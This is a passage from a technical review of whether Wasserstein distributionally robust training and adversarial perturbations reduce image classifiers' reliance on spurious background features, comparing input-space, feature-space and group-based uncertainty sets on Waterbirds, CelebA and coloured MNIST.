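where f_j is the ordinary score, and z is a random destination that is more likely if it is close to x and typical of class j's reference distribution. The model predicts the class with the highest V_j. Sun and Liu describe V_j as a worst-case score, but the formula favours destinations with high scores for every class, including the correct one. A true worst case for the loss would lower the correct class's score.

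The method was tested by training a network on CIFAR-100 and adapting it to CIFAR-10 with 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class. Random noise was added to the network's features at test time. The method beat ordinary Wasserstein DRO in all 18 combinations of noise and sample size, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points (1.5 on average). Some of this gain may come from the base-class statistics, which the ordinary version did not use in its uncertainty set.

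The method addresses scarce data more than label noise or class confusion. The CIFAR-10 tests don't show whether it helps with spurious features, because random noise disturbs core and spurious features alike. The reference distributions could also carry spurious features over from base classes to a new class. If a new class of seabird matches base classes that mostly appear over water, water will be typical under its reference distribution, and the adversary will rarely move its images onto land.

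## Whether input-space balls reach the shifts that expose shortcuts

The idea that training on pixel perturbations might reduce reliance on shortcuts combines two claims. The first is that the uncertainty set contains the shift that exposes the shortcut, such as familiar birds on new backgrounds. The second is that training against the set makes the network rely less on the spurious feature. Either can be true without the other. The set may contain new backgrounds while the adversary chooses other changes, and training on tiny perturbations can change which features a network uses even if no training image has a new background.

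### How far away a new background is

A typical input for an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose that a new background changes half of these values by 0.3 each. The Euclidean distance is then

√(75,264 × 0.3²) ≈ 82

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tests robust ImageNet networks trained with Euclidean budgets between 0.25 and 5. The largest budget is about a sixteenth of the distance to the new background. It is enough to change 278 color values by 0.3 each, which covers about 93 of the image's 50,176 pixels. In the ∞-norm, the new background is 0.3 away, almost ten times the largest budget of 8/255.

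The new background is outside a W∞ ball, based on these figures. A W1 ball limits only the average movement, so a radius of 0.82 is enough to replace 1% of the backgrounds. The table compares the three balls. Its last column is based on the 45% of Waterbirds training images that would need a new background for an even split.

| Ball | Share of backgrounds replaceable at radius 5 | Radius needed to replace 45% |
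|---|---|---|
| W1 | 6.1% | 37 |
| W2 | 0.37% | 55 |
| W∞ | 0% | 82 |

A W1 ball of radius 5 therefore contains a meaningful shift. In Waterbirds, 5% of the birds have the unusual background, so replacing another 6% with such birds would more than double the rare groups' share of the data.

But the adversary can cause errors at a lower transport cost. On CIFAR-10, perturbations with a Euclidean length of 0.5 reduced an ERM network's accuracy to 0.2%. If an ImageNet network is equally fragile, one new background has the same transport cost as about 160 such perturbations, and the worst-case distribution will consist mostly of slightly altered images. Even after training has made small perturbations harmless, the adversary may change the bird rather than the background. Repainting a bird that fills a tenth of the photograph, again by 0.3 per value, has a transport cost of only 37.

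Changing only the background of an image can greatly reduce a classifier's performance. In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) kept the objects in ImageNet photographs unchanged and used a diffusion model to search for backgrounds that would mislead a classifier. They report an average performance drop of 68.71%. Their search has no pixel budget, because the diffusion model's inputs control the size of the change.

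### What happens when the ball is large enough

Increasing the radius until the ball contains the target distribution can make the classifier useless. *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* (Frogner, Claici and colleagues, 2019) trained Wasserstein robust logistic regression on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset. The radius with the best test performance was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution. Well before the radius reached that distance, the classifier already gave both classes a probability of 0.5 for every patient.

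Frogner and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 14 datasets. For each labelled sample, they calculated the smallest radius at which the ball would include the full dataset's distribution, and trained at that radius. On all but one dataset, the classifier still gave both classes equal probability with 1,000 labelled examples, the largest number they tried, and the guarantee was no better than guessing. In the two-feature example, both coefficients likewise reach zero before the ball contains the flipped backgrounds. Frogner and colleagues' result is more worrying because their data involve no distribution shift, so the ball had to cover only the difference between a sample and the dataset it came from.

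Practitioners usually choose the radius by cross-validation, which favours a small radius because it predicts best. The resulting model may be well regularised, but the guarantee doesn't cover the true distribution. Robustness also doesn't extend much beyond the chosen radius. Frogner and colleagues found that the trained classifier did badly on some distributions only slightly outside the ball.

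Frogner and colleagues' remedy is to keep the large radius but remove implausible distributions from the ball. The adversary may use only distributions whose inputs match a large unlabelled collection and whose class proportions lie within set limits. When they supplied the true class proportions, the guarantee was better than guessing on all 14 datasets. When they instead used 95% confidence intervals for the proportions, estimated from the labelled sample, it was better than guessing on 11. They also suggest choosing the largest radius at which the classifier remains confident, for example with a median confidence of at least 0.7 on the unlabelled data.

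The source of the unlabelled data determines whether this remedy could help with shortcuts. If the images come from the same source as the training set, the constraint keeps waterbirds on land as rare as they were in training, which excludes the shift that would expose the shortcut. Images from the place where the classifier will operate would force the adversary to include the new backgrounds. The modeller would need those images before training but would not need to label them.

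### Why a spurious feature can be attractive under attack

A ball that is too small to contain the shift can still make a model rely more on the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues show this for linear regression with Gaussian data. The output depends only on the core features, plus noise, and the spurious features correlate with the core ones. The adversary may change every input by up to ε in a chosen norm, as in a W∞ ball. For a model with coefficients θ, the worst-case squared error is

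(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖∗)²

where σ² is the mean squared error on unaltered data and ‖θ‖∗ is the dual norm of the coefficients. The formula follows from two facts. The adversary can increase the size of each prediction error by exactly ε‖θ‖∗, and the average absolute value of a Gaussian error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

Robust training therefore allows a larger error on unaltered data if the coefficients become small enough in the dual norm. Suppose five features carry the same signal and only one is core. The table shows the dual norm for three ways of making the same prediction. The 1-norm attack limits the sum of the changes to all features.

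| Where the model puts its weight | 1-norm attack | Euclidean attack | ∞-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All five features equally | 0.20 | 0.45 | 1 |
| One spurious feature, rescaled to be three times as large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Under 1-norm and Euclidean attacks, using more features makes a model harder to attack, because the adversary must spread its budget across them. This benefit may explain why uniform Wasserstein training did worse than ERM in one of the SAL simulations. The benefit disappears under an ∞-norm attack, since the adversary can change every feature by the full ε at once. Using a spurious feature then helps only if its scale is larger than the core feature's, so that the same perturbation disturbs it less.

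In simulations with two core and three spurious features, Moayeri and colleagues found that models trained against 1-norm and Euclidean attacks put more of their weight on the spurious features as the attack budget grew. Models trained against ∞-norm attacks did not use the spurious features until the researchers scaled those features up. When noise then disrupted the correlation between the spurious features and the label, performance consistently fell more for models that could use all five features than for models restricted to the core ones.

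The theorem does not establish what happens to a network that has already learned a shortcut. In this regression, ERM with unlimited data does not use the spurious features, because they add nothing once the core features are known, so robust training can only increase reliance on them. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes separate core and spurious features and does not cover finite samples. In photographs, a single property such as colour can be part of both.

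### Robust ImageNet networks and backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues then examined 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s, and each group had five Euclidean and five ∞-norm budgets. The baseline for each group was an ordinary network of the same architecture.

One test used ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and swaps their backgrounds. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between images given a new background from the same class and images given one from a random class. For Waterbirds, the gap is the difference in accuracy between birds on their usual backgrounds and birds on unusual ones. The table shows how many robust networks had a larger gap than the ordinary network of the same architecture.

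| Test | Euclidean training | ∞-norm training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The gaps grew almost steadily with the budget. On ImageNet-9, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by a relative 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with a Euclidean budget of 5.

Lower general accuracy could explain part of this. The robust ResNet-50 scores 56.1% on ImageNet, compared with 75.8% for the ordinary one, and a less accurate network may do worse on any unusual image. Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two other test sets. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to the whole image, leaving the link between background and class intact. ObjectNet contains household objects photographed in unusual places, positions and orientations. The ratio of ImageNet-C accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was about the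 same for robust and ordinary networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for robust networks. This makes lower general accuracy a less likely explanation, although ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so it does not isolate the effect of the shortcut.

Moayeri and colleagues kept the ImageNet features fixed and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. Their experiment shows that robust ImageNet training produces features that make backgrounds easier to exploit, but it does not test robust training on Waterbirds itself.

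Another experiment compared how much accuracy falls when noise covers the object with how much it falls when noise covers the background. Euclidean training made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background on two datasets. Training with the ∞-norm had this effect on a dataset with ten classes but not on one with 1,000. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that when there are many similar classes, a small change to a background is enough to associate it with the wrong class. The spurious features would then have a small scale, and nothing would make ∞-norm training favor them.

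Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and green for the other five, by raising one colour channel by 0.25. They trained ordinary networks on these images and attacked them on test images with the same tints. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, and their advantage was up to four times as large as on clean images. Swapping a red tint for a green one changes 2,048 values by 0.25, a Euclidean distance of about 11, while attacks on CIFAR-10 are typically limited to 0.5. The attacker can't remove the tint within that limit, so the tint is a reliable clue as long as the correlation holds. A background can be safe to rely on for the same reason, when replacing it would move the image outside the ball.

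### When ∞-norm perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study a model in which ERM already uses the spurious feature. The label is +1 or −1. A core attribute always equals the label, and a spurious attribute equals it with probability ζ. The classifier receives only a noisy feature for each attribute, drawn from a Gaussian with covariance Σ and mean μ or −μ, depending on the attribute. A feature's separability, m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, measures how far apart its two clusters are relative to the noise. Because the core feature is noisy, the spurious feature improves predictions even with unlimited data.

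Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change with the model at every step. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Move each training example by a fixed amount in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Fit a second linear classifier to the altered examples.
4. Compare both classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious attribute is unrelated to the label (ζ = 0.5).

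Wang, Pan and Wang's results depend on the norm. Both Euclidean and ∞-norm perturbations can reduce accuracy on the balanced test data if the spurious correlation is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature. But ∞-norm perturbations can raise accuracy when the correlation is moderate, across a broad range of separabilities, or when the correlation is strong and the core feature is easier to separate. In their simulations, Euclidean perturbations brought a few scattered gains, which they attribute to noise.

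A small calculation, not taken from published results, shows where the difference comes from. It applies the same two stages to a least-squares classifier with one core and one spurious feature, each with a noise variance of 1. The ∞-norm perturbation moves each feature by 0.1, and the Euclidean perturbation has the same total length, about 0.14. Each entry below is the spurious feature's coefficient divided by the core feature's.

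| Setting | Clean data | After ∞-norm perturbation | After Euclidean perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ = 0.6, both means 1 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.110 |
| ζ = 0.95, core mean 2, spurious mean 1 | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.382 |
| ζ = 0.95, core mean 1, spurious mean 2 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

The core feature's average signal towards the correct label is μ_core, and the spurious feature's is (2ζ − 1)μ_spurious. In the top row these signals are 1 and 0.2. The ∞-norm perturbation subtracts 0.1 from both, which removes a tenth of the core signal but half of the spurious one. In this calculation, such perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature whenever (2ζ − 1)μ_spurious is smaller than μ_core. A Euclidean perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so in the top row it moves almost only the core feature.

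This condition resembles the one Moayeri and colleagues found for ∞-norm training, where the harm appears when the spurious feature has the larger scale. The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their main results suggest. They differ mainly in whether ERM relies on the spurious feature in a way that robust training could remove.

The evidence for the benefit is still limited to synthetic data and linear classifiers. Wang, Pan and Wang repeated their simulations with perturbations recomputed at every training step and found the same pattern, which supports the proxy in this setting. But their theoretical maps use a perturbation of only 0.01. They also acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so a modeller working with photographs cannot yet tell which row of the table applies.

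### Gradient penalties on CelebA and Waterbirds

Penalties on the input gradient offer a more direct test, because researchers have applied them while training on the shortcut benchmarks. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) penalised the gradient of one class's score with respect to the pixels in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*. This penalty is closely related to the loss-gradient penalty that approximates robust training with a small radius. They used a ResNet-34 and reported accuracies in per cent.

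| Method | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.9 | 94.9 | 62.9 | 87.7 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 82.7 | 92.1 | 58.2 | 85.5 |
| Group DRO | 59.4 | 95.0 | 63.6 | 87.6 |

The penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by almost 33 points and lowered it on Waterbirds by almost 5. The CelebA gain is far larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was 8.7 points for ERM and 3.6 for the penalty.

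The comparison with group DRO is much less reliable. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports group DRO at 88.9% on CelebA and 91.4% on Waterbirds, about 28 to 30 points higher than in this experiment. Either the tuning or the training set-up must have differed considerably. The table is therefore not evidence for preferring a gradient penalty to a well-tuned method that uses group labels.

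Yang and colleagues argue that penalising the gradient of a single class's score still lets the network use unreliable features that matter for other classes. Their penalty, which combines the scores of all classes, reached 85.6% on CelebA and 63.8% on Waterbirds. It avoided the drop on Waterbirds but improved on ERM by less than a point, so the choice of score cannot be the whole explanation.

The scale of the features might explain why the penalty helps on one benchmark and hurts on the other, though this is a conjecture. Hair is often a large block of colour, so changing it from blond to dark requires a large change in pixel values. The cues that separate men from women may be finer and easier to disturb. In Waterbirds, the background usually covers more of the picture than the bird does, so the spurious feature is harder to alter with small changes.

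Yang and colleagues also trained networks on BlockMNIST, which attaches an uninformative block to each handwritten digit. Their score for how much the network's output depended on that block was 3.66 for ordinary training, 3.46 with the input-gradient penalty and 2.31 for adversarial training with PGD. Adversarial training can therefore suppress irrelevant patterns. But the block does not predict the label, so a network can ignore it without losing accuracy on the training data, which is not true of a shortcut.

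### Other natural shifts

Adversarial training sometimes improves performance under natural shifts that do not break a shortcut. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on soundscapes from unattended microphones. Training on spectrograms perturbed to maximise the classification loss raised their main measure, the mean across species of each species' average precision, by up to 10.5% in relative terms. Training on spectrograms perturbed to change the network's internal representation raised it by up to 7.9%.

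These gains are on clean recordings, so they go beyond resistance to attacks. They may not come entirely from the input perturbations, because the training method also perturbs the network's weights and the ordinary baseline uses neither kind of perturbation. The shift comes from different microphones and background noise, which alter the whole recording in ways that small perturbations may partly imitate.

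On images, the results are less favourable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trains a generative model to imitate natural changes in conditions, then trains a classifier on the worst changes it can produce. It reports improvements of up to 20 to 30 percentage points over leading adversarially robust classifiers under challenging natural conditions. The comparison favours this method because its training uses information about the kind of change to expect, but the result suggests that robustness to norm-bounded pixel changes is a poor substitute for that information.

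The choice of weights to train also matters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) compares ways of making a large pretrained vision transformer robust. Its sparse method loses a smaller share of its accuracy than full adversarial training on three of five shifted test sets. These include corrupted images and newly collected photographs. Neither is designed to reverse a spurious correlation, so average results on such test sets can improve while the model still relies on a shortcut.

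### Which norms and which shortcuts

The effect of input-space training on shortcuts depends on the norm and on how easily a perturbation can disturb each feature.

| Training | Setting | Effect on spurious reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| W∞, Euclidean | Spurious features correlated with core ones | Usually increases | Linear theory; 19 of 20 comparisons on ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds |
| W∞, ∞-norm | Strong correlation, spurious feature larger or easier to separate | Can increase | Linear theory and synthetic data |
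| W∞, ∞-norm | Moderate correlation, or core feature easier to separate | Can decrease | Linear theory and synthetic data |
| W∞, ∞-norm | ImageNet backgrounds | Mixed | Larger gaps in 11 of 20 comparisons |
| Input-gradient penalty | CelebA and Waterbirds | Appears to decrease on CelebA but not on Waterbirds | One set of experiments |

The 20 comparisons in each group involve only ten networks, each tested on two datasets, so they are not 20 independent results. The contrast between the norms is still clear enough to advise against using Euclidean adversarial training to treat background shortcuts. Adversarial training with the ∞-norm could raise or lower worst-group accuracy, so the evidence supports measuring that accuracy on the problem at hand.

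None of these image experiments trains a network against a W1 or W2 ball with a shared budget. A W1 ball of modest radius can contain some new backgrounds, but these benchmarks provide no evidence that training against such a ball makes a network rely less on backgrounds.

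## Whether feature-space costs repair shortcut failures

Replacing a background changes many pixel values by a lot, so a small input-space ball rarely contains the change that exposes a shortcut. A cost computed from a network's features could be low for this change if the network encodes the background weakly, but a network that has learned the shortcut probably encodes it strongly.

### The circularity objection

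Suppose the last hidden layer of a bird classifier has two features. The background feature is +3 for water and −3 for land. The core feature, which describes the bird, is +0.1 for a waterbird and −0.1 for a landbird. The feature cost of Volpi and colleagues is half the squared distance between feature vectors, so changing the background has a cost of ½ × 6² = 18, while changing the bird to the other class has a cost of ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The modeller wants the background change to have the lower cost, but its cost is 900 times that of the bird change.

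With an average budget of 0.02 per image, the adversary can change the bird in every image while keeping the old label. With the same budget, it can replace the background in only one image in 900.

The penalty on the last layer has the same bias. Suppose the background matches the label in every training image. To reach a margin of 1, a classifier needs a weight of 1/3 if it uses only the background and 10 if it uses only the bird. A W1 ball with the Euclidean distance between features therefore penalises relying on the bird 30 times as heavily as relying on the background. As in the earlier two-feature example with the core feature discounted to a tenth, robust training takes 99.9% of the margin from the background, and the margin falls from 1 to −0.998 when the backgrounds flip.

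The argument for feature distances is circular when the network has learned a shortcut, because the modeller wants robust training to correct what the network relies on but uses that same network's features to define the transport cost.

The figures above are invented and describe a network at one moment in training. If the features keep training, the network could avoid the penalty by enlarging its core feature instead of that feature's last-layer weight. But it could enlarge the background feature just as easily, so this does not favor the bird. The digit results of Volpi and colleagues also don't show whether feature-space costs repair shortcut failures, because none of their test sets reverses a spurious correlation.

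### What a frozen encoder would have to supply

One response is to measure distance in the feature space of a frozen encoder, a network trained beforehand on broad data and left unchanged during robust training. Varied photographs show water with boats, swimmers and many kinds of animal, so an encoder trained on them is less likely to treat water as a sign of a particular kind of bird, and may represent both the bird and the scene well.

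An encoder that represents both the bird and the background may still not repair the shortcut, because the transport costs depend on the relative scale of the two features. If the encoder gives each feature the values ±1, flipping either one costs 2, robust training puts equal weight on both, and the margin after the backgrounds flip is exactly 0. To repair the shortcut in this example, the encoder must separate the two kinds of bird more widely than it separates water from land. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a general-purpose encoder, since the background often fills more of the picture than the bird.

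There is good evidence that even ordinary networks encode the core feature. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is an existing method that retrains a network's last layer on a subset of the data in which all groups are equally common. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that DFR has a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 62.6% for ERM, and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.7% for ERM. The features must already have contained the information about birds and hair for a new last layer to use it so well.

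However, DFR's success is compatible with the circularity objection, because a weak feature can be perfectly informative even if the adversary can change it at little transport cost. In the example with ±3 and ±0.1, retraining on balanced data would also work, because the last layer could give the core feature a weight of 10 and the background a weight of 0.

Training an encoder on broad data does not by itself fix the scale of its feature distances. When Moayeri and colleagues froze ImageNet features and trained a new last layer on Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds depended on how they had trained the encoder. The makers of Waterbirds pasted birds onto scenes, so a researcher can produce some pairs of images that differ only in the background and others that differ only in the bird. Comparing the average feature distances for the two kinds of pairs is a simple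 way to check an encoder before using it as a transport cost.

### A frozen feature map in domain adaptation

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, test a feature map that stays fixed during robust training. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the modeller has labelled images from a source and unlabelled images from the target, the place where the classifier will operate. Their method has five steps:

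1. Train a network on the source images, remove its last layer and freeze the rest as a feature map z.
2. Draw ten random subsamples of the source data, each a fifth of its size, and fit a logistic regression to the features of each one.
3. For each target image, combine the ten predictions into a soft label, a set of class probabilities weighted by β.
4. Let an adversary move the features z(x) by up to ε₁ and shift the weights β by up to ε₂ to raise the loss.
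5. Train a new classifier on the altered features and soft labels, and repeat the last three steps.

The limit ε₁ defines a W∞ ball around the target images instead of the training images. This avoids part of the circularity objection because the new backgrounds are already at the centre of the ball, so the high transport cost of replacing a background no longer excludes them.

For the shortcut benchmarks, Kim and colleagues use the rarest of the four groups as the target and combine the other three into the source. In Waterbirds, the target is waterbirds on land, with 56 unlabelled training images. The table gives percentage accuracy on the target group.

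| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| Group DRO on the source | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Frozen features, tuned with labelled target images | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Frozen features, tuned without them | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |
| Group DRO, also trained on labelled target images | 90.6 | 89.3 | 73.1 |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but the test has a serious weakness because each target group contains a single class. A classifier that called every bird a waterbird would score 100% on the Waterbirds target, so the gain in the table could come from recognising waterbirds on land or only from predicting "waterbird" more often. Accuracy on the source groups after adaptation would help to distinguish these explanations.

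The results also do not isolate the effect of the feature distance. Kim and colleagues varied ε₁ and ε₂ only on ordinary digit recognition, where moderate values of either worked noticeably better than setting both to zero. With ten unlabelled target images per class, accuracy depended mainly on ε₁. The feature-space ball therefore seems to help when target images are scarce, but it is unknown how much it contributed to the gains on the shortcut benchmarks.

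The ten subsamples are meant to let the adversary imitate a change in the mix of groups. In Waterbirds they can hardly do so, because all ten have much the same mix (a mean of about 37 landbirds on water per subsample, with a standard deviation of about 6). On coloured digits, the source classifier is wrong about almost every target image, so the new classifier learns the same errors from the soft labels and its accuracy stays below 8%.

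This feature map was also trained on the source data, where every waterbird appears on water. The experiment therefore tests freezing the features but provides little evidence about encoders trained on broad data. The evidence above supports the claim that a frozen foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many uses, could represent both the core feature and the shortcut. It does not show whether the resulting transport costs would favour the core feature.

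### Repricing directions in feature space

The other reply keeps the network's features but weights them differently in the transport cost. In the example with ±3 and ±0.1, with a weight of 100 on the core feature and 1 on the background, the cost of changing the bird rises from 0.02 to 200, while the cost of replacing the background stays at 18. The margin after the backgrounds flip is then +0.83, as in the earlier example with a well-chosen Λ. Any relative weight above 30 would give a positive margin.

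This works because the two features occupy separate coordinates. Suppose instead that the network stores their sum and difference, each divided by √2. It holds the same information, but changing either feature now moves both coordinates by equal amounts. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the coordinates, the cost of changing the background is 9(w₁² + w₂²) and the cost of changing the bird is 0.01(w₁² + w₂²). The ratio is 900 whatever the weights are, so a cost that weights coordinates one at a time, like SAL's, cannot correct it. A full matrix Λ can, but someone has to find the right directions.

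With group labels, the average features of each group provide a natural estimate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare the averages for the same class on different backgrounds to get a spurious direction, and for different classes on the same background to get a core direction. In their theoretical model, the error in the worst group is normally

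Φ(½S − ½C)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. S measures how far the classifier's weights align with the spurious direction, multiplied by the separation of the groups along it, and C is the same quantity for the core direction. If S is 3 and C is 2, the worst-group error is 69%. Cutting S to 1 reduces it to 31%.

Park and colleagues add a penalty on S and a reward for C to a worst-group loss, rather than using a transport cost. Their method reaches a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO in the same table. Much of that gain may come from a weak baseline, since Jo and colleagues list group DRO at 90.6%. The method improves on group DRO by 2.4 points on CelebA and 0.5 points on coloured digits.

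The formula supports the idea behind repricing, which is that suppressing one direction and protecting another reduces worst-group error. A modeller could build Λ from the same two directions, but would need to use the signed difference between averages. The published definition takes the absolute value of each entry in that difference, which can change its direction. For example, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which is at a right angle to the original.

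### Uniform and weighted costs on coloured digits

Liu and colleagues compare a uniform and a weighted cost on the same network features, using coloured handwritten digits. The training data are 20,000 images from one environment and 500 from another, and the 10,000 test images come from a third. A parameter controls the link between colour and label, and is set to 1 in the first environment, 0.3 in the second and −1 at test. They describe it as the probability of flipping the label, but a probability cannot be negative, so the values are easier to read as correlations. If so, colour predicts the label correctly in all but about 175 of the 20,500 training images, and a classifier that used colour alone would get every test image wrong.

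For uniform Wasserstein training and SAL, a three-layer convolutional network turned each image into 128 features, which robust training then treated as the inputs. ERM and IRM trained the same architecture end to end. A random 20% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that recognised every digit would score about 0.80.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.085 |
| Uniform Wasserstein training | 0.48 |
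| IRM | 0.51 |
| SAL | 0.57 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 |

Uniform Wasserstein training raises accuracy from 0.085 to 0.48, but a classifier that gives every image the same answer also scores about 0.50. The rise could therefore mean that training suppressed colour and digit alike, rather than removing most of the harm that colour does. Frogner and colleagues found that large Wasserstein balls produce this kind of indifference. The two-stage procedure could also account for part of the rise, because Liu and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary classifier trained on the same 128 features.

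The comparison between SAL and uniform training is fairer, because both use the extracted features. SAL's 9-point advantage is direct evidence that changing the features' transport costs can help. As in the earlier simulations, though, environment labels may explain much of the gain, since IRM also uses them and comes within 6 points of SAL. SAL also closes only about a quarter of the gap between guessing and 0.80. Mixed coordinates may be one reason, since nothing forces the 128 features to separate colour from shape.

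### The case for modelling group proportions

Jo and colleagues argue that a single Wasserstein ball is the wrong uncertainty set for shortcut shifts, whatever features it uses. They say these shifts change both how common each group is and what its members look like, and that the set must allow for both changes.

On the Waterbirds dataset, worst-group accuracy measures performance on a distribution that consists entirely of one group, such as waterbirds on land. If labels cannot change, every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the training data has the same share of waterbirds as the training data, 23%, so the ball excludes a test set of only waterbirds, whatever its radius. Group DRO includes such a test set by giving all the weight to the 56 training images of waterbirds on land.

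Suppose the label shares stay fixed and every waterbird moves to land. The adversary must then replace the background of 1,057 images, or 22% of the training set. To allow this, a W∞ ball needs a radius as large as the distance between the two backgrounds, which is 6 in the example with ±3 and ±0.1. Changing the bird takes a distance of only 0.2, so the same ball also lets the adversary put a landbird in every picture labelled "waterbird". Changing the group proportions instead raises the share of waterbirds on land without allowing these mislabelled images.

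Reweighting the groups is not enough on its own, because group DRO assumes that each group's training images represent the group well. This is doubtful for a group with 56 images. If those images happen to show mostly ducks, giving them more weight will not teach the network about gulls. A Wasserstein ball around each group can add new images.

Jo and colleagues therefore combine the two in what they call a hierarchical ambiguity set:

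𝒰 = { Σ β_g Q_g : β is any set of group proportions, and W∞(Q_g, P_g) ≤ ε_g for every group g }

P_g is the training distribution of group g, and Q_g is a distribution the adversary may substitute for it. The transport cost is the distance between representations in the last hidden layer, and the adversary cannot change labels. Setting every ε_g to zero gives group DRO, and treating the whole dataset as one group gives an ordinary W∞ ball.

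The radius for a group of n_g images is ε/√n_g, so smaller groups get larger balls. The radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land. A single ball around the whole dataset would give both groups the same radius, even though an average over 56 images is a much less reliable estimate for its group.

In each training iteration, the adversary takes one gradient step on an example's feature vector and projects the result back into the group's ball. The algorithm then raises that group's weight according to the resulting loss and updates the network to reduce the weighted loss. Because the adversary edits features directly, it may produce feature vectors that no image would, so the training objective is an upper bound on the true worst case.

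### Tests with changed minority groups

The standard benchmarks contain little change within groups, so Jo and colleagues made new versions of three of them, altering only the smallest group:

- In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in training and seabirds, such as gulls and puffins, at test.
- In CelebA, the blond men have no glasses in training and wear glasses at test.
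- In coloured MNIST, the red digits labelled "high" are upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test.

They chose ε using held-out training images, without looking at the shifted test data. They arranged each group's training images in a line by similarity, using the visualisation method t-SNE, and held out the images at both ends for validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs for the shifted versions.

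| Test set and method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ERM | 3.4 | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Original, group DRO | 73.1 | 90.6 | 89.3 |
| Original, hierarchical set | 73.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Shifted, group DRO | 65.9 | 91.7 | 59.8 |
| Shifted, hierarchical set | 71.8 | 93.7 | 72.1 |

On the original benchmarks, almost all of the improvement comes from group DRO. It raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 28 points over ERM, and the feature-space balls add another 0.2 points. On the shifted benchmarks, the balls add between 2 and 12 points. When Jo and colleagues held the other settings fixed on shifted Waterbirds and CelebA, raising ε above zero also improved worst-group accuracy. The feature distance therefore helps mainly with variation within a group, and much less with the shortcut between groups.

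Scores on Waterbirds are higher after the shift than before it because the original dataset mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, and the shifted version corrects those labels. With corrected labels and no shift, group DRO scores 94.1% and the hierarchical set 95.1%. The 12-point gain on CelebA was probably measured on few images, since the original test set has only 180 blond men and most of them do not wear glasses.

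Jo and colleagues also trained with a standard Wasserstein ball, using the same feature distance and training settings. They plot its worst-group accuracy on shifted Waterbirds and CelebA over a wide range of radii, and report that it is significantly below the hierarchical set's 93.7% and 72.1% at every radius. A badly chosen radius is therefore unlikely to explain the standard ball's failure.

This is the most direct test of the question, and its result is evidence against using the feature-space ball alone. But the two methods differ in more than the shape of the set. Only the hierarchical set uses a group label for every training image, and the shared training settings may suit that set better. The comparison also covers only the shifted benchmarks. If the standard ball was a W∞ ball, like the balls inside the hierarchical set, the adversary could not concentrate its budget on a few images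 and replace their backgrounds completely, as it could in a W1 ball.

Group DRO uses no feature distance, yet it reaches 91.7% on shifted Waterbirds, only 2 points below the hierarchical set. Most of the hierarchical set's advantage over the standard ball on this test must therefore come from group labels and changing group proportions.

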